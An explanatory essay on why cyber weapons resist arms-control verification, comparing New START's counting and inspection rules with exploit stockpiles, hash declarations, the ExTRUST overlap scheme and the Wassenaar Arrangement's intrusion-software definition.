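# Why cyber capabilities resist counting, inspection and numerical limits, and whether AI models do too

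## What arms limits measure and what a cyber capability is made of

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold, test or sell. Most such agreements depend on verification, which is how each side checks that the other keeps to the terms. Inspectors count missiles and take samples in chemical plants, and satellites photograph what governments would not choose to show. So far, no treaty caps offensive cyber capabilities, meaning everything a state needs to break into and affect another's computers. *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* (Roguski, 2021) puts the number of states with such capabilities at more than thirty. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) reports that a year later over forty had publicly set up some sort of military cyber command. Officials and researchers mostly attribute the lack of limits to four things, which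 Roguski lists: the difficulty of defining a cyber weapon, the civilian uses of the same tools, the need for secrecy, and the difficulty of verifying a limit. Advanced AI models raise the question of whether they too resist such limits, since a trained model is also a file that its owner can copy.

### Four ways to check a limit

In *Verification in Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) draw on earlier work by the physicist Götz Neuneck to divide verification into four operations: locating items, counting them, measuring some property of them against a threshold, and tracing their transfer.

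Locating, counting, measuring and tracing weapons each have a familiar physical form. Satellites could locate Cold War missiles because the missiles sat in fixed silos. International Atomic Energy Agency staff could count the equipment in Iran's nuclear plants under the agreement that took effect in January 2016. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited measurable features of large warships, namely their tonnage and the caliber of their guns. Tracing happens mainly through export licences. A firm that wants to sell sensitive equipment abroad gives the authorities its technical details, and the authorities compare these with internationally negotiated thresholds. *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2021) takes this procedure as a starting point for assessing malware. Treaties combine these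 operations. New START, the 2010 agreement on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied heavily on locating and counting.

Data fits this scheme badly. Reinhold and Reuter point out that anyone can duplicate a file perfectly, split it across machines in several countries or hide it in the apparently empty space of a disk, which leaves little for an inspector to locate or count. They see more promise in thresholds, because an outsider could measure a facility's power supply, cooling, network bandwidth and number of maintenance staff without reading anything on its computers. These rough measures show how big a facility is and whether it is growing, but very little about what the people inside are doing. A fixed cap also allows more computing as hardware improves. In Reinhold and Reuter's example, the computing possible under a cap of 10 kilowatts would increase markedly within a few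 years.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

In principle, a state could make cheating visible by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere at any hour. Coe and Vaynman therefore find it puzzling that arms control is rare. Arming is expensive (military spending took about 2.2% of world output in 2016), and with enough access neither side would need to trust the other. They think arms control is rare because inspectors who come to look for one thing also see other things.

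They put this into a model with two states. State B may arm in secret and state A watches. In each period B can pay a cost *k* to try, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

*S* is the extra value that the deal creates for the two states together, and so the most A can offer B for complying. *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once armed, *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ, a number below one, discounts the next period. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the attempt or by facing the finished weapon. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, less the cost. A higher τ increases the left side, so the inequality sets a minimum for how well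 A must be able to observe B. That minimum rises when B can arm quickly or when the new weapon would greatly change the balance of power.

If A's own spies and satellites reach the minimum, the two sides need no inspections. If they fall short, B has to allow inspections, and then there is also a maximum, because the more A learns about B, the better A would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, A gains more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some workable deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat.

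The naval treaties needed no inspectors because shipyards took years to build a battleship and did it mostly in the open. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to verify. Civilian factories could switch to making warplanes, so only inspections could have shown whether a country was complying. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors wanted access to presidential palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam Hussein also lived in them, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and Washington took this as a sign of hidden weapons, which turned out not to exist.

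Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem by agreeing to more limited inspections. Talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles stalled in the early 1980s over an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, which American officials eventually realized they could not accept in their own country. The treaty the two sides later reached was less intrusive. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

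All this fits the theory very well, but the fit calls for some caution because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and had to infer motives from what officials said and wrote. For Iraq, they have unusually direct evidence from captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. Their claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off is much harder to establish, because the two governments had other disputes.

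*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) splits the trade-off into two constraints and uses them to compare twenty-four military technologies. The detection constraint is the difficulty of gathering enough information to notice a violation. It tightens when a weapon looks like its civilian counterpart, as many military drones do. The disclosure constraint is the harm done when an inspection reveals secrets beyond what is needed to check compliance. It tightens when a technology is used throughout a state's armed forces and economy. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed models may learn the weak points of every other drone made there. Technology is not the only factor in arms control. In a 2026 book, Vaynman traces some agreements to the uncertainty that follows domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader. Still, the physical differences between weapons matter a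 good deal. Coe and Vaynman remark that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large and easy to distinguish from civilian objects.

### A flaw in a picture reader

An ordinary act, such as opening a picture on a phone, helps show what inspectors of cyber capabilities would look for.

A program that displays a picture first reserves a block of memory for it. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.6.1* (2025) describes a flaw in the Mac software that does this, through which a malicious image file could make the program write data outside the block. The neighbouring memory sometimes holds data that determines what the program does next, so an attacker who controls what is written there may be able to take over the program. SecurityWeek reported that the same flaw affected iPhones and iPads.

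The mistake in the software is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. An image file built to trigger it is an exploit. The flaw was a zero-day while Apple did not know about it and so had no fix. The patch is the update Apple released on 20 August 2025, which added the missing check on where the program writes. By then, according to a report Apple had received, someone may already have used the flaw against particular people in what the company called an extremely sophisticated attack. In September 2026, Apple patched another zero-day in its graphics software, this one reported by Meta's security team (Kovacs, 2026, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*).

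Definitions of "zero-day" vary slightly. Google's threat researchers use the term for any vulnerability that attackers exploit before a public patch exists, which can include flaws the vendor knows about but hasn't fixed. Using that definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts cover only zero-days that attackers used and defenders caught, and every one on the 2025 list now has a patch. They leave out the zero-days that governments and companies are holding in reserve.

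One vulnerability is often not enough to break into a device. Modern phones put several barriers between an incoming file and the core of the system, and attackers get past them with an exploit chain, which is a series of exploits used in sequence. Some of the chains that researchers discovered in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities.

Old flaws remain useful too. By the figures Smeets gives, vendors of industrial control software took an average of 150 days to patch a vulnerability, and their customers then had to install the patch. In December 2016 the Russian hacking group Sandworm used a known flaw in Siemens equipment during an attack that blacked out parts of Ukraine. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, AI is also shortening the time available for patching by letting attackers use flaws sooner after they are published.

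### Delivery, exploit, payload

An exploit only provides a way into a system. In *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, Herr and Rosenzweig (2015) compare a cyber weapon to a gun, which has a stock, a barrel and ammunition, and likewise divide malicious software into three parts. Roguski uses the same division to explain why inspections would be so hard.

The means of delivery, or propagation method, carries the code to its target. It can be an email attachment, a compromised website or a USB stick. In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in 2020, the attackers got into the source code of a widely used network management program, and the vendor's own update servers delivered the infected version to customers.

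The exploit uses a vulnerability to let the rest of the code run. The vulnerability need not be a bug in the strict sense. The Love Letter virus of 2000 spread as a file named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. Windows hid the last part of the name, so people opened the program thinking it was a harmless text file.

Once inside a computer, the payload produces the effect the attacker wants. The payload of one worm in the late 1980s changed users' passwords and displayed an anti-nuclear slogan. Other payloads steal files, encrypt them, or interfere with machinery that the computer controls.

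Programmers write an exploit to fit a particular target and a payload to achieve a particular effect. Exploits are therefore easy to combine with different payloads, while a payload takes more work to repurpose. Herr and Rosenzweig argue that only the payload separates a weapon from other malicious software, and that it must be able to destroy data or equipment or disrupt a service. They exclude espionage tools because they consider copying a file electronically no more the use of a weapon than stealing it on paper. This distinction is reasonable in law but awkward for an inspector, because a spy and a saboteur can use the same delivery method and exploit and differ only in the payload, which arrives last.

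States have not agreed on this or any other definition. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study by international law experts, based its definition on a tool's effects. Herr and Rosenzweig object that a limit on stockpiles needs a definition that applies before anyone uses the weapon.

### Everything around the code

The three-part model covers the software but leaves out most of what a state pays for. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021) counts skills, including those of organizations, as part of the capability. Smeets lists people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organizational structure, and puts people first. People have to find vulnerabilities, write and test the code, and run the operation. A cyber command also employs linguists, lawyers and specialists who choose targets.

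Infrastructure comes in two kinds, control and preparatory. Attackers use control infrastructure, such as web addresses and the servers that send orders to infected machines, during an operation and generally abandon it if the operation fails. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US election. Preparatory infrastructure lasts longer. It includes databases of possible targets and simulated networks for training and testing, known as cyber ranges.

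A cyber capability also includes access, a working way into one specific network. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, broke into the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011, until it reached the core of the company's systems. Such access exists on somebody else's computers, and an owner who finds it can end it.

Skill and access can replace a zero-day. Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency, told a conference that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without a zero-day.

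Seven properties of this mixture of code, people and access bear on whether an inspector could locate, count, measure or trace it, and on what the inspected state would give away in the process:

- Intangibility: code and know-how have no weight or fixed place, and copying them leaves the original where it was.
- Dual use: security testers, spies and soldiers work with many of the same tools.
- Perishability: a patch, or a defender who notices an intruder, can make a capability worthless.
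- Small footprint: the work goes on in offices, on ordinary computers.
- Dependence on the target: the same code can wreck one system and do nothing to another.
- Hidden testing: a state can rehearse an attack on a private cyber range.
- Reuse by others: anyone who gets hold of the code may be able to turn it on new victims.

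## New START's declarations and inspections applied to a store of exploits

New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, shows in detail what it takes to check a numerical limit. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) gives its dates. The two countries signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. In 2021 they extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Sobhan's *New START* (2026) reports that this left the two countries without limits on their nuclear stockpiles for the first time in decades.

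### What the treaty counted

The central article of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* mainly sets three limits. Each side had seven years to reduce its forces to at most 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. (A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile.) Each side could choose its own mix within these limits.

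A numerical limit means little until both sides agree how to count. For missiles, New START counted the reentry vehicles on board, the cones that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. It counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many bombs or cruise missiles it could carry, so fifty bombers with room for ten weapons each would have added 50 to the total instead of 500. Bombers did not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting the weapons on board would often have given zero.

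The bomber rule affected how big a cut the treaty seemed to make. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the 1,550-warhead limit about 30 percent below the 2,200 that the previous treaty allowed. New Paradigms Forum's critical essay *The "New START" Agreement* counters that the previous treaty set a range, and that a country already near the bottom of it would have to remove only 150 warheads. It adds that, because of the bomber rule, the treaty might not require any cut in deployed warheads. This is a fair complaint about disarmament, but the rule did not harm verification, because both sides applied it to the same aircraft and could see them.

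Other conventions settled the count without anyone having to look inside the hardware. A launch canister counted as holding a missile from the time it left the facility where the missile was installed until the missile was fired or removed. The treaty also required nuclear and non-nuclear versions of the same type of heavy bomber to look different.

Under New START, a new missile began to count when it first left its production facility, a silo when its door was first installed and closed, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building. A satellite could in principle photograph each of these events.

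### Lists, visits and satellites

The two governments kept a shared database of their weapons and notified each other of changes through dedicated offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, which neither side could publish without the other's agreement. The treaty also required deployed land-based launchers to stay at missile bases and deployed bombers at air bases. Spare missiles could be kept only at certain kinds of facility, and moving one from one such facility to another could take no more than 30 days.

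Inspectors therefore only had to compare the list with what they found. "Type One" inspections went to missile, submarine and air bases, where inspectors checked the numbers and types of weapons and how many warheads the missiles carried. "Type Two" inspections covered weapons that were not deployed, and previously declared sites that a country said it no longer used. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* gives the yearly quotas as ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections, compared with 28 inspections under START I, the 1991 treaty. It argues that the smaller number was enough, because one Type One visit combined two earlier kinds of inspection and Russia had fewer sites left to check.

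Satellites monitored the sites between visits. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means (the intelligence tools that side used to check compliance) and not to hide weapons from them. The treaty still allowed the usual covers at missile bases and shelters against the weather.

All this applied only to the weapons the treaty defined. After the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department criticized it for leaving out tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more than the United States, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

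### A ceiling of 200 exploits

Suppose two governments agreed to hold no more than 200 exploits each, and tried to verify the limit with declarations and inspections like New START's. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, give reasons to expect this to be difficult. States find it hard to measure their relative strength in cyberspace, predict the military effect of new techniques, monitor compliance and enforce an agreement.

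Negotiators would have trouble even choosing a unit to count, since a chain of three exploits could be one item or three. They could settle that by convention, as New START did for bombers. But a nuclear warhead can destroy almost any target, while some cyber weapons, as Borghard and Lonergan point out, need unique tools and access for one specific system. Two stocks of 200 might therefore be very unequal, and each side would have to see the other's stock to find out. Borghard and Lonergan think skill is easier to judge than stock, but they see no practical way to write a limit on it, especially since it isn't confined to governments.

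The two governments would then exchange declarations. Declaring a missile base reveals little that satellites have not already shown, but if a government listed its exploits and named the affected programs, the other side would learn where to look for flaws. Declaring only the total would be harmless, but the other side would have nothing to check it against.

Identifiers are useful on missiles because building another missile takes a factory, but they fail on exploits because anyone can copy a file after an inspector has tagged it, and the copy has the same tag. Anyone can also change a few characters and get a file that works just as well but no longer matches the tag. Copying makes disposal hard to verify too. Under New START, satellites and inspectors confirmed that a country had eliminated or converted a weapon, but an official who deletes a file in front of an inspector shows only that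 one copy is gone.

Notifications would be awkward too. An exploit doesn't leave a production facility as a missile does. It may come from an employee's laptop or from a broker that buys exploits from researchers and resells them. It can also stop working on the day a vendor releases a patch. A government that promptly removed such exploits from its total would reveal to its rival which patches had disabled them.

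Under New START, a side that thought a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging could raise it in a joint commission. This procedure suited nuclear weapons, whose development was slow and often visible to the other side. New cyberattack techniques, however, can appear with little or no warning, and Borghard and Lonergan expect that a cyber agreement could be out of date almost as soon as the parties signed it.

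### Inspection gives the exploit away

New START's inspectors could manage with eighteen visits a year because missiles, unlike code, had to be at certain places. Roguski concludes that on-site inspections would need access to a government's entire network, which no state would accept. Borghard and Lonergan reach the same conclusion because programmers can write malicious software almost anywhere. They add that inspectors would learn the weak points of every network they searched, so the inspection itself might violate the agreement it was meant to enforce.

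Reinhold and Reuter note that finding an attack tool would not prove a violation either, because security staff use penetration-testing tools, which attack a network to find its flaws. They see a possible exception in custom software written solely for attacks, but most attacks so far, including those that observers attribute to states, have used off-the-shelf tools.

Even if inspectors find the right file, they have to read it to know what it is. Roguski's main objection is that this reveals the code. Once other states know the code, they can patch their systems and update their malware detection, and the weapon stops working. He applies this to the payload as well as to the exploit. Counting the warheads on a missile leaves the missile working as well as before, but an inspector who reads an exploit learns what is needed to block it, and perhaps to use it.

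Confirming what an exploit does takes nearly as much information as defeating it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that leaves little or no room between the minimum an inspector must learn and the maximum the inspected state can safely reveal. The objection is strongest for zero-days. An exploit for a flaw that already has a patch loses less when an inspector reads it, because it works only on systems whose owners have not installed the patch.

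### How the US government treats disclosure

The United States already has a procedure for deciding when to disclose a vulnerability, although no treaty requires it. A government agency that discovers a flaw that is not yet public submits it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from several departments then decide whether to tell the vendor, who can write a patch, or to keep the flaw secret for a time so that spies, soldiers or police can use it.

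Rob Joyce, who had moved from the National Security Agency (NSA) to the White House as cybersecurity coordinator, described the process in 2017 in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. The board that decides whether to keep a flaw secret weighs four groups of interests: defence; intelligence and law enforcement operations; commerce; and relations with other countries. The Departments of State and Commerce take part alongside the security agencies. When the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider the decision regularly.

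Joyce wrote that telling vendors about every flaw immediately would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because adversaries would keep looking for flaws and using them. He said the government must guard the flaws it kept secret as carefully as the armed forces guard their conventional weapons. He knew of no country that disclosed every flaw it found.

Curtis Dukes, a former NSA official, estimated that the agency disclosed more than 80 percent of the vulnerabilities it found, and Joyce put the share closer to 90 percent, according to Defense One (2017). These percentages are of limited use for arms control because the total is unknown and the flaws an agency keeps are probably the ones it values most. Joyce denied that the government had massive stockpiles and promised annual reports with statistics, but a foreign government would have had to trust what he said.

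### Spying in place of satellites

If inspectors cannot come in, each side could try to check the other from outside. Satellites can photograph a missile field from orbit, but the closest equivalent for exploits is to break into the other government's networks. Borghard and Lonergan argue that this could undermine the stability the agreement was meant to create. A state that discovers the intruder may be unable to tell whether he is checking compliance, carrying out ordinary espionage or preparing an attack, and it may respond as if to an attack.

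Security agencies also could not accept New START's rules protecting satellite monitoring if negotiators applied them to exploits. A promise not to interfere with the other side's means of checking would oblige a government to leave foreign hackers in its networks after finding them, and a promise not to conceal anything could rule out encryption.

Intruders who found a violation would still have to persuade others of it. Borghard and Lonergan point out that not every party to a treaty can confidently trace a cyber operation to its source, that a violation may come to light long after it happened, and that a state may not have a suitable response available by then. Nuclear arms control has similar enforcement problems. Russia said it suspended New START partly because the two sides were carrying out the treaty unsatisfactorily, and the French Foreign Ministry, in *Expiry of the New START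 Treaty* (2026), holds Russia responsible for the treaty's end. Russia suspended its participation even though the missiles could be counted, so enforcement problems explain less about the lack of cyber treaties than monitoring problems do.

### Declaring a hash instead of the code

A government could declare its exploits without revealing them by depositing a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string, or to find a second file with the same string.

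The government would hand over the list of strings and keep the files. If it later showed a file, anyone could apply *H* to it, compare the result with the list and confirm that the file had existed when the government handed over the list.

Unfortunately, a limit depends on a different fact. Call everything the government holds *S*, and the items whose hashes it has deposited *D*. By showing files on request, the government can prove that it really had the items in *D*:

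*D* ⊆ *S*

To check a ceiling of 200, the other side needs to know the reverse, that everything the government holds is on the list:

*S* ⊆ *D*

However carefully the other side checks *D*, it learns nothing about an exploit that the government never hashed. This is the completeness problem.

New START's database could not prove that Russia had no undeclared missiles. To rule them out, the United States relied on satellites and on the fact that missiles are large, need crews and maintenance, and were allowed only at certain places. An undeclared exploit takes up only a few kilobytes or megabytes and can be stored on any disk. To find it, inspectors would have to go back to searching every network, which the hashes were supposed to make unnecessary.

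The list could also contain fakes, because the hash of a holiday photo looks just like the hash of an exploit. The other side could pick a few entries at random and ask to see the files. This would catch a government that padded its list, but it would not detect exploits left off the list. The government would also lose the use of any exploits it had to show.

Hashes might help a little after an attack. If a victim recovered an exploit and traced it to a state, the victim could check whether the exploit's hash was on that state's list. But the attacker may have changed a character or two since depositing the hash, so failing to find a match would prove very little.

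### Measuring the building and logging the traffic

Inspectors could instead leave the files alone and rely on Reinhold and Reuter's outside measures, such as power supply and cooling. Reinhold and Reuter give an example from 2013, when the security company Mandiant used the expansion of network capacity as part of its evidence for a Chinese army hacking unit. Such measures are much too coarse for a store of exploits, because a government could double its stock without any visible change in its electricity use. The measures make more sense for activities that need a lot of electricity, such as training large AI models.

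Reinhold and Reuter also suggest monitoring a network's traffic. Monitors at its connections to the outside could record who sends data to whom, when and how much, and detect the use of services that disguise where traffic comes from. They could also recognize some exploits in use by comparing the traffic with public databases of known flaws. Each new entry in the records would be cryptographically linked to the ones before it, so the host couldn't edit an entry afterwards without invalidating all the later ones.

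This might deter some careless operations, but the other side learns only about use, not possession, because an exploit that sits unused on a disk produces no traffic. Zero-days are missing from the databases, so the monitors could not recognize them directly, and attackers can encode even known exploits so that common detection methods miss them. The protected log can show that nobody altered its entries, but it may be incomplete because the host may have another connection that nobody is monitoring.

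### Comparing stocks in private

*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more modest scheme, without ceilings. It is based on the idea that rival states probably hold some of the same exploits. A vulnerability that a rival also knows is worth less to its holder, because the rival may already have protected itself, and is more dangerous to keep, because the rival can use it too. Each state would therefore have a reason to get the flaw patched if it knew about the overlap, but at present it doesn't know. Joyce made a related point in defence of secrecy when he wrote that the US government could see so little of what its adversaries had found that it was unlikely to close the same holes they were using.

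The system that Reinhold and colleagues propose would find the overlaps without revealing anything else. It uses multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their own data secret. Each state enters descriptions of the vulnerabilities it holds, and the system reports a match when two states have entered the same one. Any participant can run the comparison at any time without asking the others, and nobody can withdraw or alter an entry later.

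The designers wanted each honest state's secrets to stay safe even if every other state in the group cheats. They rejected the easier option of doing the comparison inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, because every state would then have to trust that the country that made the chips hadn't built in a back door.

For the comparison to work, two states that found the same flaw separately must describe it identically. Hashing their exploit files would not work, since two programmers will write different code for the same flaw. Reinhold and colleagues instead build a standard description from three items: the class of weakness, the affected product, and the function in the program that contains the flaw. They take the first two from existing public catalogues. Because these descriptions are short and predictable in form, there is good reason to use the more elaborate cryptography.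 If they were protected only by a plain hash, a rival could hash millions of plausible descriptions and see which ones appeared on the list.

The scheme avoids the completeness problem because it doesn't need complete lists. A state can leave out its best exploits, and the others still benefit from any match among the rest. But because states can leave exploits out, the scheme cannot enforce a limit. A match also reveals to each state that another holds the same flaw, and a state that would rather keep using the flaw can do so. The descriptions are still imprecise. Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that two different flaws can end up with the same description, which would produce a false match, and that one flaw can end up with two descriptions, so the states that share it would not find out.

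## The Wassenaar Arrangement's attempt to define intrusion software

Before governments can limit something, they have to agree on what it is. For hacking tools, they have come closest in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The group dates from 1996 and has 42 member states. They agree on lists of goods to control, and each state decides under its own law which exports to allow.

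In December 2013, the members added hacking tools to the dual-use list. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* traces the decision to revelations in 2010 about repressive governments' use of digital surveillance. Several of the firms that supplied those governments were European, and some of their products had helped governments pursue journalists and activists. Britain and France took the initiative. According to IFEX, Britain wanted to control what it called "offensive cyber tools". Access Now gives the products of FinFisher and Hacking Team as examples of what the control was meant to cover. Both companies sold software for secretly breaking into computers and phones.

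### The definition, clause by clause

The new list entry depends on the term "intrusion software", whose definition has two parts. A program must meet at least one condition in each part.

- **How it gets past defences.** Someone has "specially designed or modified" the program to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures.
- **What it does.** The program takes or changes data, or it modifies "the standard execution path" of another program so that instructions from outside can run.

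The words "specially designed or modified" are meant to exclude software that escapes detection by accident. Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls, according to the notes to the list, reproduced in cyberwar.nl's *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013). Protective countermeasures are techniques that make it safer to run code. One is address space layout randomization, which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Another is sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach on the device.

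In the second half of the definition, the condition about data covers both spying and sabotage, since it includes programs that copy files and programs that wipe them. The condition about the execution path describes what most exploits do. For example, when a malicious picture makes a phone run an attacker's instructions, the program that reads the picture has left its standard path.

The definition explicitly excludes some common products, including debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes, and reverse-engineering tools, which help people work out how a finished program functions.

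Intrusion software is not itself on the control list, which confused many readers. As Just Security pointed out, the list covers other products built to work with it. Exporters needed a licence for systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and for technology (in effect, know-how) for developing it. There were good reasons to leave out the software itself, since people whose phones a government has infected carry it across borders without knowing it, and researchers who study malicious code have to send each other samples.

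### Three things that cross a border

Suppose a security company sells a penetration-testing tool to a foreign bank that wants to test its own network. The tool puts a small program on the bank's computers that hides from the antivirus software and carries out the tester's instructions. That program is intrusion software, and the tool that generates and delivers it is on the control list. The definition has worked as written, because a spy could use the same tool in the same way. But it doesn't consider whether the target agreed to the attack, as the bank did here.

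Security updates are a less obvious case. Some servers have to run day and night, so engineers repair their software while it is running, a practice called hot-patching. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues explain in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014) that the patching program typically searches the memory for the parts that randomization has moved, then changes what the running software does. Under a literal reading of the definition, the program has defeated a protective countermeasure and modified an execution path, just as an exploit would.

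In the third example, a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's product and sends the company a bug report with proof-of-concept code that demonstrates the flaw. If the code gets past the product's protections, it is probably intrusion software, and so the researcher could send it without a licence. But an explanation of how to build such code, which would help the company understand the exploit, might count as controlled technology and need a licence.

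The list also omits much of what attackers use. A broker who sells only a finished exploit is selling intrusion software, which the list does not control. In 2007, attackers flooded Estonian government and banking websites with traffic until people could not use them. Such a flood falls outside the definition because it neither takes data from the target nor runs code on it. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not need any special software.

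### The researchers' objections

Bratus and colleagues object that the definition describes a technique that has legitimate uses as well as malicious ones. Their main example is Detours, a Microsoft software library that intercepts a program's functions and redirects them. Engineers use it to monitor, debug and patch software, and people who write malicious code use it too. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's execution path, at a time when Microsoft offered no such protection.

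These examples fit mainly the second half of the definition, which weakens them. Microsoft did not specially design Detours to escape antivirus software. Hot-patching is a better example because it has to get around randomization to work. Even so, an engineer who wants to know whether his product needs a licence has to guess how an official will read "specially designed".

The exclusions did not reliably protect legitimate tools either. A debugger contains a component that interrupts another program and takes control of it. Bratus and colleagues worried that if a researcher developed that component separately, a judge might decide that it was no longer a debugger. They also worried about automatic exploit generation, in which software searches a program for flaws and produces working exploits to prove that they are dangerous. This helps developers decide which bugs to fix first, but the list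 controls tools that generate exploits.

They proposed replacing intrusion with exfiltration, the secret sending of data out of a computer without the user's informed permission. This would cover most spyware and exclude Detours. It suits the control's human rights purpose well, but it wouldn't help limit weapons, because a program that destroys a power station's computers doesn't need to send anything out.

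### The American rule and the revisions

The objections became much louder when the United States tried to put the control into law. On 20 May 2015, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. It named penetration-testing products among the controlled goods and counted proprietary vulnerability research as controlled technology. Officials could ask an applicant for the relevant source code, and they would normally refuse a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities or a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence.

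The bureau asked whether this would harm legitimate research and received 264 comments. In joint comments, the digital rights organization EFF (2015) and other groups supported the aim of keeping surveillance tools from repressive governments but warned that the rule would affect important research and testing tools. Technology companies and security researchers objected too. The US government withdrew the rule and went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

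Wassenaar members revised the intrusion software controls in 2016 and 2017. They substituted the narrower term "command and control" for "operation" and "communication with". Security specialists use that term for how attackers direct infected machines. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the 2017 changes also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and products limited to basic software updates. The controls still cover penetration-testing tools.

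In October 2021, eight years after the Wassenaar agreement, the United States issued a new rule that it could apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) justifies the rule on the grounds that the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage and disruption. This time the bureau added a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations. But *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, says the exception depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow range of exports.

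The control is still in place in 2026, but the members would find it hard to extend because they decide by consensus and Russia is a member. When Switzerland proposed a control on another cyber-surveillance tool in early 2024, experts doubted that it would pass. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russian vetoes on several other additions have led the EU and a growing number of states to adopt controls outside the arrangement.

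### Why an export list can live with a vague boundary

The Wassenaar definition should be judged as part of an export list, not a disarmament treaty. An export list needs only a workable boundary, because the licensing officer only has to decide whether one product may go to one buyer. According to Reinhold's *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), Germany's export office generally authorizes sales to EU and NATO countries. For other destinations, it considers the buyer, the open and hidden purposes of the purchase, and the political situation.

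Export licensing doesn't require anyone to know how many hacking tools exist, or even what would count as one tool, so nobody has to check that a list of them is complete. A dishonest exporter can still avoid applying for a licence. Exporters who do apply show their code to their own government, not to a rival that would use it to patch its systems.

The Wassenaar control on intrusion software is good evidence that cyber weapons can be regulated even though they are hard to define. How well the control works is less certain. Wassenaar has no means of enforcing its lists, and members apply them differently. Israel isn't a member, but its law automatically adopts all the Wassenaar controls. The United States still blacklisted the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2021, so listing an item evidently doesn't determine which sales a government will allow.

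Roguski doubts that the same definition could support an arms control treaty. Governments can accept licences for companies that sell intrusion software abroad, but their own police and spies rely on the same kind of software, and a limit based on intrusive properties would apply to that too.

### Definitions by effect and by intent

If intrusion is too broad a criterion for a treaty, negotiators could try to define cyber weapons by the harm they do. The Tallinn Manual defines them as cyber means of warfare that are used, designed or intended to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. This excludes a program that only copies files. Lin's definition in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* includes programs that expose secrets, so spyware counts as a cyber weapon.

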